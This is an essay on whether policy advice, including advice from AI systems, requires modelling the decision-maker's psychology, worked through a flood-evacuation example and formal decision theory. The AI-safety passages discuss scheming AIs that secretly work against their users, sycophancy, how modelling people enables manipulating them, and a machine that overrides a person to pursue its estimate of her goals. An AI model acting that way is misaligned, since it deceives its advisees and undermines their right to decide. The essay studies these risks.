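# Does good policy advice require a model of the decision-maker's psychology?

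## What a policy adviser needs to know

Policy advice is the analysis and recommendations that officials, outside experts and, lately, AI systems give to the people who decide what a government does. Scholars have usually treated advising as applied knowledge. As Filgueiras recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and Public Policy* (2025), Harold Lasswell, the political scientist who laid the foundations of the field, saw public policy as problem-solving, in which somebody understands a problem, knows something about solutions, and connects the two. That leaves open how much the adviser must also know about the decision-maker. The adviser presumably needs to know her aims, and perhaps also her mistaken beliefs, vanities and fears. Knowing her that well may help the adviser to serve her better, and also to steer her.

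Suppose a minister must decide by 6 p.m. whether to evacuate a river town of 40,000 people. Forecasters give the levee a 30 per cent chance of failing overnight. The minister is the advisee, the person who receives the advice and makes the decision. Her adviser might know five different things.

A policy adviser needs a domain model, which is knowledge of how the policy area works. If a minister is deciding whether to evacuate a town, this includes how fast the river is rising, what state the levee is in, how many hours it takes to empty the town, and how many people will drown if the water comes while they sleep. The adviser also needs a world model, which covers the wider conditions in which the order will take effect, such as whether there are enough buses, whether the mayor will cooperate, and how many residents will stay put whatever the minister says. A world model includes institutions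 and other people's reactions, but not the minister. The adviser's picture of the mayor and the residents is a third-party model. Where it predicts how their beliefs or behaviour will change after an order or a broadcast, it is also a response model.

The adviser also needs to know the minister's goals, because hydrology alone cannot determine whether she should order an evacuation. Let *p* be the chance that the levee fails, *L* the loss that an evacuation would avert if it did fail, and *C* the harm done by evacuating, whether or not the levee fails. She should give the order when *pL* > *C*, that is, when *p* is greater than *C*/*L*. The domain model supplies *p* and the outcomes that make up *L* and *C*, such as deaths, lost working days and the risk that frail hospital patients will not survive the journey, but not the rate at which she trades one against another. If she counts the averted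 loss as ten times the harm of evacuating, her threshold is 10 per cent. If she counts it as only twice the harm, the threshold is 50 per cent. A forecast between those two figures would justify evacuating in the first case but not in the second.

Her beliefs are another separate matter. She may think the chance of failure is 5 per cent because that was the figure at noon, and an adviser who knows this knows what to correct. The last category is her biases and emotional triggers. Two years ago she ordered an evacuation, the river stayed within its banks, and the newspapers mocked her for a week. She dreads a repeat. None of this appears in the inequality, because *p*, *L* and *C* are the same whether she is timid or brave, but it affects whether she will act on the answer and which words would persuade her.

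An adviser can learn a good deal about the minister without knowing any of that. Her private secretary may have noticed that she followed the flood agency's recommendation on six of the last ten occasions. Such a record or estimate of what a person does, without the reasons, is a behavioural model. It puts her adherence level, the probability that she follows a recommendation instead of her usual practice, at 0.6. A psychological model explains why she acts as she does, including the mockery and the dread. The record is enough for the adviser to see that the advice may fail, but knowing the psychology also helps the adviser see which of her reasons to address.

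### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion, in the broad sense, is changing someone's belief or choice through communication, whether fairly or unfairly. Telling the minister that the noon figure is out of date is clearly fair persuasion. Manipulation is harder to define, and philosophers disagree about what it is.

An influential account treats secrecy as the defining feature of manipulation. *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence a person's decisions covertly, by targeting and exploiting her vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. On this account, an adviser who wants the town left alone manipulates the minister by slipping the old press cuttings into her evening folder as if by routine, but not by telling her openly, "you are thinking about last time."

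Robert Noggle's 1996 account of manipulation focuses instead on how the influence affects its target. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) discusses it alongside rival accounts. Noggle holds that there are ideals for beliefs, desires and emotions. Beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the choice, and fear should fit the danger. To manipulate someone is to try to make her fall short of these ideals, as the influencer understands them. The press cuttings are manipulative by this test too, since they draw the minister's attention to her reputation and away from the levee. But an adviser who is sincerely and wrongly terrified, and who frightens the minister, has misled her without manipulating her, because the adviser believes the fear fits the danger.

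Both accounts have trouble classifying pressure. Nagging and peer pressure are rarely covert and need not cause a false belief or an inappropriate emotion, yet people commonly call them manipulative. Noggle's own solution, published in 2025, is that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, and that giving in to pressure against one's better judgement is also a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince. For judging advisers, it is enough to define manipulation roughly as influence that works by bypassing or exploiting a person's judgement instead of informing it.

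Even so, ordinary advice can fall on either side of the line. An adviser has to say either that the levee has a 30 per cent chance of failing or that it has a 70 per cent chance of holding, and the choice may matter. Some evidence suggests that patients choose an operation more readily when told of a 90 per cent survival rate than when told of a 10 per cent fatality rate. Defenders of "nudges", small deliberate changes in how a choice is presented, sometimes argue that since some framing is unavoidable, choosing one on purpose cannot be manipulative. The encyclopedia's objection is an analogy with a crowded subway car. Passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival out of the door to make him late for a job interview. I think the objection is right as far as it goes, and it shows where knowledge of the advisee matters.

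An adviser has to choose between two wordings even without knowing how the minister reacts to them, but knowing makes it possible to choose the one that gets the order signed. Personalisation means fitting a message to data about its recipient. It is not always innocent, but it can be, as when an adviser uses a map because the minister reads maps more easily than tables.

Machines raise the question of whether manipulation requires intent. The encyclopedia describes an algorithm that tests versions of a digital platform and keeps those that increase a target behaviour, such as voting for a certain candidate. It could settle on influences that anyone would call manipulative if a human used them, even though there is no intention behind them. Some philosophers conclude that manipulation needs no intent, others that such a system manipulates only in a looser sense. Michael Klenk proposes that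 the manipulator is negligent because he does not care whether his method shows the target any reasons. The practical danger for the minister is much the same on all these views.

### Three answers

The most demanding view is that good advice requires a full psychological model of the person being advised. Its best support comes from theories of how governments decide. Filgueiras describes a tradition, going back to Herbert Simon and Charles Lindblom, in which policy does not move directly from problem to solution, because decision-makers have limited powers of reasoning and psychological factors affect what they do. If that is so, a recommendation that suits the levee but ignores the minister may not be adopted. An adviser who knows about the mockery can also raise it openly and help her discount it, without manipulating her. People also state their goals badly, so an adviser who understands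 why the minister wants something may notice what she forgot to ask for.

At the other extreme is the view that an adviser needs only a domain model and a world model. The adviser sets out the chance of failure, the likely deaths and the cost of each option, and the minister applies her own values. This has democratic appeal because it leaves the weighing to someone voters can remove. In a related argument from AI safety research, *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) imagine an advanced AI system that designs a mass transit network for a new city. They would trust a good-looking design more if the system had no model of people, because judges are a weaker check on a system that models them. They are writing about AI systems in general and do not claim that their arguments are decisive. They also concede the main difficulty, which is that people will ride the trains, so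 the task is hard even to specify without modelling people. The flood adviser likewise has to account for residents who may refuse to leave. A workable version of this view therefore has to allow models of third parties and exclude only the model of the minister.

A third answer, between these two, is that the adviser needs to know what the minister wants, what she believes and what she has done in the past. If she follows advice about 60% of the time (an adherence level of 0.6), the adviser has reason enough to pair the evacuation order with measures that help if she declines to sign it, such as moving the hospital patients before dusk and opening a school on high ground. The adviser does not need to know why she might decline.

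The middle position is open to two objections. Ten of the minister's past decisions may be a poor guide to an eleventh in new circumstances, where an account of her reasons might still apply. A sufficiently detailed record can also become a means of influencing her. The algorithm that keeps whatever works has only a behavioural model, and it may find her weak points without any theory of them. The middle position is therefore safer than the full model only if the record stays coarse, or if the adviser uses it to plan and not to choose words. Supporters of the two positions disagree about whether knowing her reasons makes the recommendation better or only makes her more likely to accept it.

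### Why the question matters for AI

Shrewd human advisers have long understood their ministers. With AI advisers, developers have at least some say in what the adviser learns, and several proposals depend on giving early powerful systems a limited job. *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, describes a large job in which AIs would do nearly all the work of making their successors safe, manage outside risks and make strategic decisions. The essay recommends handing this over to AIs only slightly more capable than the work requires, partly because less capable systems are less likely to be "schemers" that secretly work against the people relying on them. It also discusses deferring task by task, with humans making the strategic choices until later systems can do so. Even then, it describes a hurried handover as hugely risky.

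Goldhaber's *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* describes something closer to the minister's adviser. He imagines trusted AI advisers for every government and every citizen, which would help them recognise dangers such as a runaway acceleration in AI development and coordinate a response. The objections he lists include sycophancy, where advisers tell people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, and the risk that advisers gradually displace the human decision-makers.

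The limits on the job make such plans safer only if a system can do the job within them. If strategic advice needs only a domain model, a world model and the advisee's stated goals, developers could use a system that is poor at reading individuals. It might still give bad advice, but it would be less able to persuade anyone to follow it. If good advice needs a full psychological model, any system fit for the job already has much of what it would need to manipulate the minister. Kumar and Garrabrant write, "Human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space." A small error in building a system that models people could therefore produce one that manipulates them.

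The proposals do not always separate advice from persuasion. *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach* lists argument, persuasion and advice together as ways for AIs to work with people. Redwood Research expects its AIs to buy time for safety work partly by advocating for policy and coordinating with foreign adversaries. These tasks require models of third parties. Forecasting how publics and adversaries will react has its own dangers, even when the adviser knows nothing about the person it advises.

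### What politicians ask chatbots now

So far, politicians' known questions to chatbots have mostly been about the policy domain. Peter Kyle, then the UK's technology secretary, asked ChatGPT about AI adoption by small and medium-sized businesses. Its answer cited limited awareness, regulatory worries and a lack of government support, according to UKTN's *Tech secretary turns to ChatGPT for advice on AI, podcasts and quantum* (2025). He also asked for definitions of technical terms. His department insisted that none of this replaced officials' advice. In one question that did involve himself, Kyle stated his ministerial post and asked which podcasts would reach a wide audience suited to his responsibilities. ChatGPT suggested The Infinite Monkey Cage and The Naked Scientists, according to City AM's *Tech secretary Peter Kyle asks ChatGPT about UK businesses, AI and podcasts*. Kyle's department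 later refused a request for the chatbot records of all UK ministers (DSIT, 2025).

His successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business since taking office in September 2025, according to Tech.eu's *AI minister shuns ChatGPT for ministerial business* (2026), which drew on a freedom of information request made in April. Both use AI privately. AI also reaches ministers through their officials, so avoiding chatbots does not keep AI out of their work. *The silent coup* (Dunn, 2026) reports that the government used AI to analyse departments' bids for money in the 2025 Spending Review, and that an act of parliament contains text from a language model.

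Members of the US Congress are more open about using AI. NOTUS's *Lawmakers Find a New Legislative Assistant* reports that dozens of them regularly use some kind of AI. The fullest account is a Washington Post investigation based on interviews with more than two dozen lawmakers and staff, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer in August 2026 as *Chatbots are doing the work of Congress with little oversight*. Senator Tommy Tuberville talks to ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid on long drives across Alabama. Representative Mike Flood asked a chatbot where private equity was buying up family homes while he was working on a housing bill, and Senator Elizabeth Warren uses AI to look up demographic information. Staff go further. One aide drafts appropriations amendments with Microsoft's Copilot, and a subcommittee used AI to suggest witnesses for a hearing and questions for them.

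A few of these uses already involve models of people. One Republican aide gave Claude years of text messages and had it build a database of every reporter he had dealt with, including what he had pitched, what they accepted and which exchanges went badly. The database is effectively a behavioural model of those reporters. A Democratic office has been exploring how to feed a chatbot its member's past statements so that it can write in his voice. Hours of a senator's spoken questions could also be used to build a model of the senator, even if no one plans to do so.

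The rules deal mainly with constituents. House guidance lets staff use a chatbot to draft a reply to a constituent but forbids them to tell it who the constituent is. Most of the staff the Post interviewed did not know the rules. Senator Elissa Slotkin's office has a stricter policy that bars staff from uploading personal information about constituents or the senator.

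## Advising from facts and stated goals alone

The strongest case for leaving the advisee's psychology out of advice starts from examples like Peter Kyle's question to ChatGPT about AI in small businesses. The question contained nothing about Kyle himself, yet the answer could be useful to him, and just as useful to an opponent who wanted the opposite policy. Better information about the world helps anyone who can use it, whatever their goals and prior beliefs. The American statistician David Blackwell formalized this idea as a theorem in the early 1950s.

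### Blackwell's theorem

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses "experiment" to mean anything whose outcome depends partly on the true state of the world and partly on chance, such as a flood forecast. The paper starts from a definition by the mathematicians Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman. Experiment A is more informative than experiment B if, whatever actions the decision-maker can choose from, she can achieve with A every pattern of expected losses that she could achieve with B. Blackwell also introduced a second way to compare experiments, which does not mention decisions.

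Write θ for the state of the levee, which tonight either fails or holds. A report σ is a table of chances σ(*s* | θ), the chance that the forecaster sends message *s* when the state is θ. Another report σ′ is a garbling of σ if someone who sees only the message, and never looks at the levee, could produce σ′ by swapping each message for another, perhaps with the help of dice. In symbols,

σ′(*t* | θ) = Σₛ *K*(*t* | *s*) σ(*s* | θ),

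where *K*(*t* | *s*) is the chance of swapping *s* for *t*. *K* does not depend on θ, because the person doing the swapping knows nothing about the levee beyond the message.

Now take a minister with prior beliefs μ(θ) and utility *u*(*a*, θ) from action *a* in state θ. She picks the best action after each message, so the value of a report to her is

*V*(σ) = Σₛ maxₐ Σ_θ μ(θ) σ(*s* | θ) *u*(*a*, θ).

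The theorem is that σ′ is a garbling of σ if and only if *V*(σ) ≥ *V*(σ′) for every prior, every utility function and every set of actions. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds a third equivalent condition, that every decision strategy available with σ′ is also available with σ.

The easy half of the theorem is that if σ′ is a garbling of σ, σ cannot leave a minister worse off than σ′ would, because she can randomize σ herself to produce σ′ and then act as she would have with σ′. The surprising half is that if σ′ is *not* a garbling of σ, somebody with some set of goals would do better with σ′. Blackwell (1951) proved this second half only for two states and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, Blackwell (1953) credited Sherman and Stein with the result for experiments with finitely many outcomes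 and gave a new proof without that restriction.

Suppose that on ten threatening nights the flood agency forecasts the chance that the levee will fail. It gives 5 per cent on six nights, 35 per cent on two and 80 per cent on two, and failures over many years match these figures. A press officer who converts the figures into an alarm that sounds only above 50 per cent garbles them. The alarm is silent on eight nights, when the average chance of failure is 12.5 per cent. The textbook treatment in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives another way to recognise the better report, which is that it spreads the reader's beliefs more widely around the same average. The average is 26 per cent under both reports, but the full forecast can move the reader's estimate to 5, 35 or 80 per cent, while the alarm can move it only to 12.5 or 80.

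Blackwell's 1951 paper also shows that someone who sees only a set of probabilities can make every decision the raw data would have allowed. These are the probabilities of each state given the data, calculated as if all the states had been equally likely at the start. A levee has two states, so a single probability can replace all the data from river gauges, soil surveys and rainfall radar. If a minister's prior beliefs differ from the even odds used in the calculation, she can multiply the odds implied by that probability by her own prior odds, which the adviser doesn't need to know.

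### Forecasting for strangers

Forecasting agencies already work roughly like this, publishing the same figure for farmers, hospitals and people planning a picnic. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) gives government weather and epidemic forecasts as its example of a single prediction that must serve users with arbitrary goals.

*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) describes a repeated game in which a forecaster announces a probability each day without knowing the agent's utility function, and the agent takes whatever action would be best if the probability were right. If the forecasts are well calibrated, so that it rains on about 30 per cent of the days with a 30 per cent forecast, then every possible agent has low regret. Regret is how far an agent's total utility falls short of what she would have got by following a forecaster who announced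 the long-run average every day. It is low if it grows more slowly than the number of forecasts, so that the shortfall per forecast shrinks towards zero.

Forecasters more often judge themselves by a single score, such as the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a good Brier score does not protect every agent. The score averages over many possible users, so it can be good even when forecasts are bad near the probability at which a particular minister would change her decision. They propose U-calibration instead, which measures the regret of the worst-served user, and show that keeping it low is necessary and sufficient to protect everyone. This is also easier to achieve than ordinary calibration. For events that either happen or don't, considering only users who choose between acting and not acting gives the worst-served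 user's regret to within a factor of two, so the evacuation order is a more general example than it looks.

The comparison with the long-run average is a weak test. An agency that announced 26 per cent every night would be perfectly calibrated but would not help anyone decide which nights to evacuate. Calibration makes a forecast safe to act on, but ranking forecasts by how informative they are also requires Blackwell's ordering. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) combines the two ideas in a measure called the informativeness gap, which is zero exactly when one calibrated forecaster is at least as useful as another for every decision.

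### What the reader must do with the report

All this assumes that the minister gives the report unlimited attention, updates her beliefs correctly, has a source she can trust and acts on what she concludes. Each of these assumptions can fail (many advisees ignore advice, for example), and the adviser does not need the same knowledge of the minister in every case.

Trust is more fragile than the calibration results suggest, because a calibrated forecaster may not be impartial. *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* (2025) studies a sender who looks for the calibrated predictor that best serves his own interests. In the flood example, suppose evacuation costs 20 and averts a loss of 100 if the levee fails, so the minister evacuates only when the chance of failure is above 20 per cent. An adviser who dislikes evacuations could announce "12.5 per cent" on all eight nights, although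 the real chance is 5 per cent on six of them and 35 per cent on the other two. The levee does fail on 12.5 per cent of such nights, so auditing his calibration would not expose him. The minister never evacuates, and on each of the two riskier nights she accepts an expected loss of 35 when evacuating would have cost 20.

This adviser needed to know the minister's threshold, which she may well have told him, but he didn't need a theory of her mind. Keeping advisers ignorant of psychology therefore does not protect a perfectly rational minister from a dishonest adviser, though she can protect herself by insisting on the more detailed figures.

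A better argument for modelling the decision-maker's psychology is that people may update their beliefs incorrectly. Whitmeyer (2023), in *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, studies people whose revised probabilities differ from those given by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. In his example, a person thinks a good outcome is 50 per cent likely. She can do nothing, for a payoff of 0, or take a gamble that gains 20 if the outcome is good and loses 30 if it is bad. The gamble is worth taking only if the good outcome is more than 60 per cent likely. She then sees evidence that should raise her estimate to 56.25 per cent, but she overreacts and raises it to 62.5 per cent. She therefore takes the gamble and loses 1.875 on average, whereas without the evidence she would have done nothing and received 0.

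Underreaction does subtler damage, because it can make a more informative report less useful. Suppose she moves only half as far from her starting estimate of 50 per cent as she should. A coarse report would leave a correct reasoner at either 0 or 75 per cent, and a finer one would split the 75 into 62.5 and 87.5. With the coarse report, she reads 75 as 62.5 and rightly gambles. With the finer one, she reads 62.5 as 56.25 and declines a gamble she should take. The coarse report is worth 5 to her and the finer one about 4.6, even though the finer one ranks higher in Blackwell's ordering.

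Whitmeyer proves that this does not depend on the particular numbers. Among updating rules in which a person's belief depends only on what the correct belief would have been, Bayes' rule is the only one under which extra information never hurts and always helps with some decision. Overreaction is more dangerous than underreaction, because the losses it can cause have no upper limit, while an underreacting person is never worse off with some information than with none. The best report for someone who updates imperfectly therefore depends on how she updates, and an adviser who knew that could in principle choose better.

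This point has limited force for two reasons. First, the adviser needs to know only how far the minister's beliefs move, which he can record without knowing why. Second, much of the trouble arises when he gives her evidence and leaves her to work out the probability. If he gives her the probability and she adopts it, as the agent does in Kleinberg and colleagues' game, she cannot make a mistake in updating. She may instead keep the noon figure of 5 per cent in mind and move only a third of the way towards the new figure of 35, in which case she ends up at 15 per cent and does not evacuate the town. But an adviser who has asked what she currently believes can tell her what the river has done since noon.

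In *Optimal Attention Management*, Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei (2020) study an adviser whose only aim is to help a reader decide well. Absorbing information takes the reader effort, so she may ignore some of it. When there are just two possible states, such as a levee that fails or holds, the adviser should disclose everything, because the information can only help her tell the two apart and she cannot misuse it by being inattentive. With three states, he may do better to withhold something. In their example, a teacher prepares a student for an exam in which each statement is true, false or uncertain. If attention takes fairly little effort, the teacher should present some of the true and false statements as uncertain, and if it takes more, she should present the uncertain ones as leaning towards true or false. In both cases the student attends more closely to the remaining information and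 gets a better mark.

The reason is that the student makes a distinction only when it improves his answer enough to justify the effort. Confusing "true" with "false" moves his answer twice as far as confusing "true" with "uncertain", so in the model he keeps making the coarser distinction until attention takes four times as much effort as it did when he gave up on the finer one. To choose well, the teacher has to know how much effort attention takes the student and what he believed beforehand. These are facts about his mind, though limited ones. A flood adviser who must cover several towns, a hospital and a failing bridge might want the equivalent facts about the minister, none of which concern her fears or vanity.

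### One word for two ministers

A minister who skims a full report uses her own priorities to decide what to skip. But if her adviser has only ten seconds on the telephone, enough to say "alarm" or "no alarm", he has to decide what to leave out.

The minister still faces a cost of 20 and a possible loss of 100. Her successor accepts the same facts but puts the loss at 40, so he should evacuate only if the chance of failure is above 20/40, or 0.5. On a night when the chance is 0.35, giving that exact figure serves them both. She evacuates because her expected loss of 35 exceeds the cost of 20, while he does not because his expected loss is only 14.

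If the adviser sets the alarm to sound above 0.2, it sounds at 0.35, and the successor who acts on it pays 20 to avoid an expected loss of 14, which leaves him 6 worse off. If the adviser sets it to sound above 0.5, it does not sound at 0.35, and the minister bears an expected loss of 35 when she could have paid 20, which leaves her 15 worse off.

This problem remains even if both ministers know exactly how the alarm works and reason perfectly about it. An alarm set at 0.2 sounds on four of the ten nights described above. The average chance of failure on those four is 57.5 per cent, so the successor is right to evacuate whenever he hears it. He still wastes 6 on each of the two nights when the chance of failure is 35 per cent, because he cannot tell them from the other two. The expected costs, averaged over all ten nights, are as follows.

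| What the minister receives | Minister (loss of 100) | Successor (loss of 40) |
|---|---|---|
| The full probability | 11 | 8 |
| An alarm above 0.2 | 11 | 9.2 |
| An alarm above 0.5 | 14 | 8 |

The full probability is at least as good as either alarm in both columns, as Blackwell's theorem requires, but neither alarm beats the other in both. Blackwell's ordering is partial because it ranks two reports only when one is a garbling of the other. Blackwell showed in 1953 that, with two states, one can make the whole comparison by counting two kinds of error. The alarm at 0.5 misses 38 per cent of the failures and sounds on 5 per cent of the nights when the levee holds. The alarm at 0.2 misses only 12 per cent of the failures but sounds on 23 per cent of the nights when the levee holds. Which alarm is better depends on how bad a flooded town is compared with a needless evacuation.

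A recommendation such as "evacuate" is also a one-word message, and it depends on a threshold for acting. An adviser who doesn't know the minister's threshold has to use his own or guess. The pure form of the no-psychology view, in which the adviser works from facts alone, therefore succeeds when he can hand over the full forecast but fails when he has to be brief or make a recommendation. Most advice to ministers is brief. However, the only other thing the adviser needs is the minister's ratio, such as 20 to 100 or 20 to 40, and he can ask for it.

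### Asking for goals

There is a discipline for asking. Ronald Howard, a Stanford engineer, gave decision analysis its name in the 1960s, and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out its standard methods for conflicting aims in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The analyst begins by getting the decision-maker to list what she cares about, here perhaps deaths and lost working days. He then asks how much of one she would give up for some of the other, and uses her answers as weights. In the simplest version the value of an option is a weighted sum,

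*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + …,

where each *v* measures how well the option does on one aim and each *w* is the weight she has given it. The sum is legitimate only if the rate at which she trades one aim for another does not depend on how the remaining aims turn out. If she would accept more lost working days per life saved when the hospital is safe than when it is in danger, the analyst needs a more complicated formula.

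Suppose a domain model estimates that evacuating a town would lose it 20,000 working days, and that 50 people would die if the levee failed with everyone at home. Asked how many lost working days she would accept to prevent one death, the minister says 2,000. Preventing 50 deaths is then worth 100,000 working days to her, so evacuation is justified when the probability of failure is above 0.2. Her successor says 800, which lowers that value to 40,000 working days and raises the threshold to 0.5. Once a minister has given this one number, the adviser can compare the threshold with the probability of failure on any night and say whether to evacuate.

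A careful analyst may also ask the minister directly how likely a failure would have to be before she gave the order. If she says 50 per cent, her two answers conflict, and he asks her to decide which one she stands by. He does not have to work out whether she misheard him, forgot the hospital or remembered the headlines from last time.

The interview takes time, and a politician may not want a record of how many working days she thinks a life is worth. An adviser might therefore prefer to work out her goals from what she has done instead.

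### Inferring goals from behaviour

Suppose that the minister has ordered evacuations when the risk was 60 and 80 per cent, but declined to order one at 35. Her threshold appears to lie somewhere between 35 and 60 per cent, so the adviser might infer that she puts the loss an evacuation would prevent at about 40, against a loss of 20 from the evacuation itself. But she may put the preventable loss at 100, as she would say if asked, and have held back at 35 per cent because she dreaded being mocked again. The adviser should leave her alone at 35 per cent if the first explanation is right, and urge her to act if the second is. If he mistakes dread for a goal and leaves her alone, her expected loss rises by 15. If he mistakes a goal for dread and persuades her to evacuate, it rises by 6.

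More observation will not settle what a decision-maker wants. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017), a theoretical paper on machine learning, examines the general problem. Engineers often want a machine to learn what people want by observing them, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning. The usual method assumes that people choose the best action, or usually choose it and sometimes slip at random. But people make the same kinds of error repeatedly, such as overrating the present or fixing on irrelevant numbers, and this misleads a method that relies on errors cancelling out.

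Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person by a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. Her reward function describes how much she values each action in each situation. Her planner turns that reward function into behaviour, and it includes all her rationality and biases. Her policy π is what she would do in every possible situation, and a pair (*p*, *R*) fits her if *p*(*R*) = π. To make the observer's task as easy as possible, they assume he knows π completely and so can predict everything she will do. They then ask whether he can work out from π what she wants and how she goes wrong.

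The observer cannot work out the minister's goals from her behaviour alone. For any reward function, a planner that ignores the reward and always produces her policy π fits her behaviour perfectly. Every set of goals is therefore compatible with everything she has done or would do. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the observer does on her behalf, some reward function he cannot rule out makes his regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

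A scientist would reply that countless theories fit any set of data and that one should choose the simplest. This reply usually works. The more original part of the paper shows why it fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they describe three absurd explanations of any behaviour:

- The person wants nothing, and behaves as she does by rote.
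- She is perfectly rational, and what she wants at every moment is to do exactly what she is doing.
- She is perfectly perverse, and does at every moment what she least wants to do.

Any explanation that fits the minister's behaviour must contain enough information to generate it, so no explanation can be much shorter than a bare description of π. Each of the three absurd explanations adds only a few lines of program to that description. They are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be, and a preference for simplicity gives no reason to reject them.

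Another explanation fits the minister's behaviour as well as the sensible one does. In it, she wants the opposite of what she really wants and plans in exactly the opposite way, so the two reversals cancel and her behaviour is the same. A minister who wants to save the town and is fairly good at it acts just like one who wants to drown it and is correspondingly bad at that. The program describing the second minister needs only two extra minus signs, so we cannot tell the two ministers apart by choosing the simpler explanation.

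It can be proved that the absurd pairs are nearly as simple as possible, provided the programming language is reasonable and not rigged, say, to give the true explanation a one-character name. Penalising explanations that take long to compute does not fix the method either. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complicated than the absurd ones. A true account would have to say how much each bias distorts each decision, and why irrelevant numbers sway people more when they price chocolate than when they price wine. People also disagree about what counts as a bias, and the same person changes her mind when the questions come in a different order. But the case against simplicity does not depend on this conjecture, because even if the explanations were only tied, simplicity could not decide between saving the town and drowning it.

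People can judge what others want. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must therefore share assumptions about which goals are likely and what behaviour is reasonable, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and hope that a small number of them would be enough for a machine to infer the rest.

The result is a problem for the view that an adviser needs a full psychological model. Such a model is supposed to separate the minister's aims from the biases that obstruct them, so that the adviser can serve the aims and correct for the biases, but her record cannot show which is which. An adviser who decides that her reluctance is dread has assumed something about what a sensible minister would want, and that assumption may be his own preference for evacuating. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann raise the worse possibility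 that a machine built to maximise its estimate of a person's goals will often do better by that estimate if it overrides her, since she pursues those goals imperfectly and their formalism has no term for her right to decide for herself.

A behavioural model avoids the difficulty because it only predicts what the minister will do. The pairs that fit her all predict the same behaviour, so an adviser who only wants to know whether she will sign tonight does not need to choose among them.

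Asking the minister what she values also largely avoids this problem, though for a different reason. Her answers are still behaviour, and a theorist could attribute them to some further bias, so taking her at her word is itself a normative assumption. But nearly everyone shares that assumption, and unlike a record of past evacuations, she can correct a misunderstanding. Her statement also has authority whether or not it accurately describes her psychology. The voters gave her the decision, so if she says on reflection that a life is worth 2,000 working days, her officials should use that figure, even if a psychologist suspects that she really values it at 800.

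### Goals that form in the asking

The phrase "on reflection" is a problem because it assumes that the minister already has a figure to report. Many experiments suggest that people often do not, and that they construct an answer when asked, partly from the question itself.

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic did some of the earliest of these experiments, including one on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review by Slovic, describes a typical pair of bets. One offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Each bet was worth 9 chips on average, and a chip was worth 25 cents. Gamblers first chose between the bets and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the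 two about equally often, but 87 per cent of those who chose the safer bet put a higher price on the one they had rejected.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott ran experiments designed to discredit the finding of preference reversals. They used real incentives and controlled for thirteen possible flaws, including the fact that the earlier experimenters were psychologists. The effect persisted, even when later researchers raised the stakes and put the cash on the desk in front of the subject. The reversals disappeared in experimental markets with repeated trials, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but a minister who decides on one or two evacuations in her career does not work under those conditions.

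The leading explanation is that different questions draw attention to different things. People asked for a price start from the amount of money they could win and adjust it, usually by too little, whereas people asked to choose look for a reason and find it in the options' most important feature. Slovic reports a test comparing two road safety programmes, one of which saved more lives at a higher cost per life. When people chose between them, 67 per cent took the one that saved more lives. Other groups saw the same options with one figure missing and filled in the number that would make the two programmes equally attractive. Their answers implied that only 4 per cent would have preferred the programme that saved more lives.

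Both methods are standard ways of asking people what they value, but the interview about the levee used only matching, since each question asked the minister for a number. The analyst could instead have asked her to choose: "There is a 35 per cent chance of failure; do you evacuate?" If she is like the people in the road safety study, she may say that she would give up 800 working days to prevent one death, which implies a threshold of 0.5, but answer the choice with a firm yes, which implies a threshold below 0.35. The difference between the minister and her successor could then appear in one person, depending on which question she was asked. An adviser who asked only one of the questions would partly make her decision for her, quite possibly without noticing.

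How far these findings apply to ministers is open to argument. The experiments used gamblers and members of the public, who faced unfamiliar choices. In another study, 41 per cent of people ranked an improvement in air quality and a better computer differently when choosing between them than when pricing them, but most did not. A minister who has spent ten years on flood policy may have firmer views than someone answering a questionnaire on an unfamiliar subject, although officials too are subject to framing effects. Some preferences are also surely stable. An adviser can assume, without interviewing the minister, that she wants to keep the town from flooding. The instability affects how much of one thing she values she would give up for another, which an adviser working from facts and stated goals alone needs to know.

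Lichtenstein and Slovic still saw a point in asking people what they prefer. With Robin Gregory, they argued in 1993 that people who design surveys on the value of the environment should work "not as archaeologists, carefully uncovering what is there, but as architects". The designer should break the question into parts, take people through each one, and help them build a value they can defend. In a later book, *The Construction of Preference*, Lichtenstein and Slovic warned that people who construct preferences on the spot use whatever cues are available, including misleading ones. An adviser who helps people construct their preferences chooses many of those cues. Slovic's review, which has the same title as the book, discusses the philosopher Douglas MacLean, who saw the same problem in medicine. A doctor who lays out a patient's options helps form the preference that she will then respect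 as the patient's own. MacLean thought that doctors should do this knowingly and without dominating the patient, but he offered no simple rules for it.

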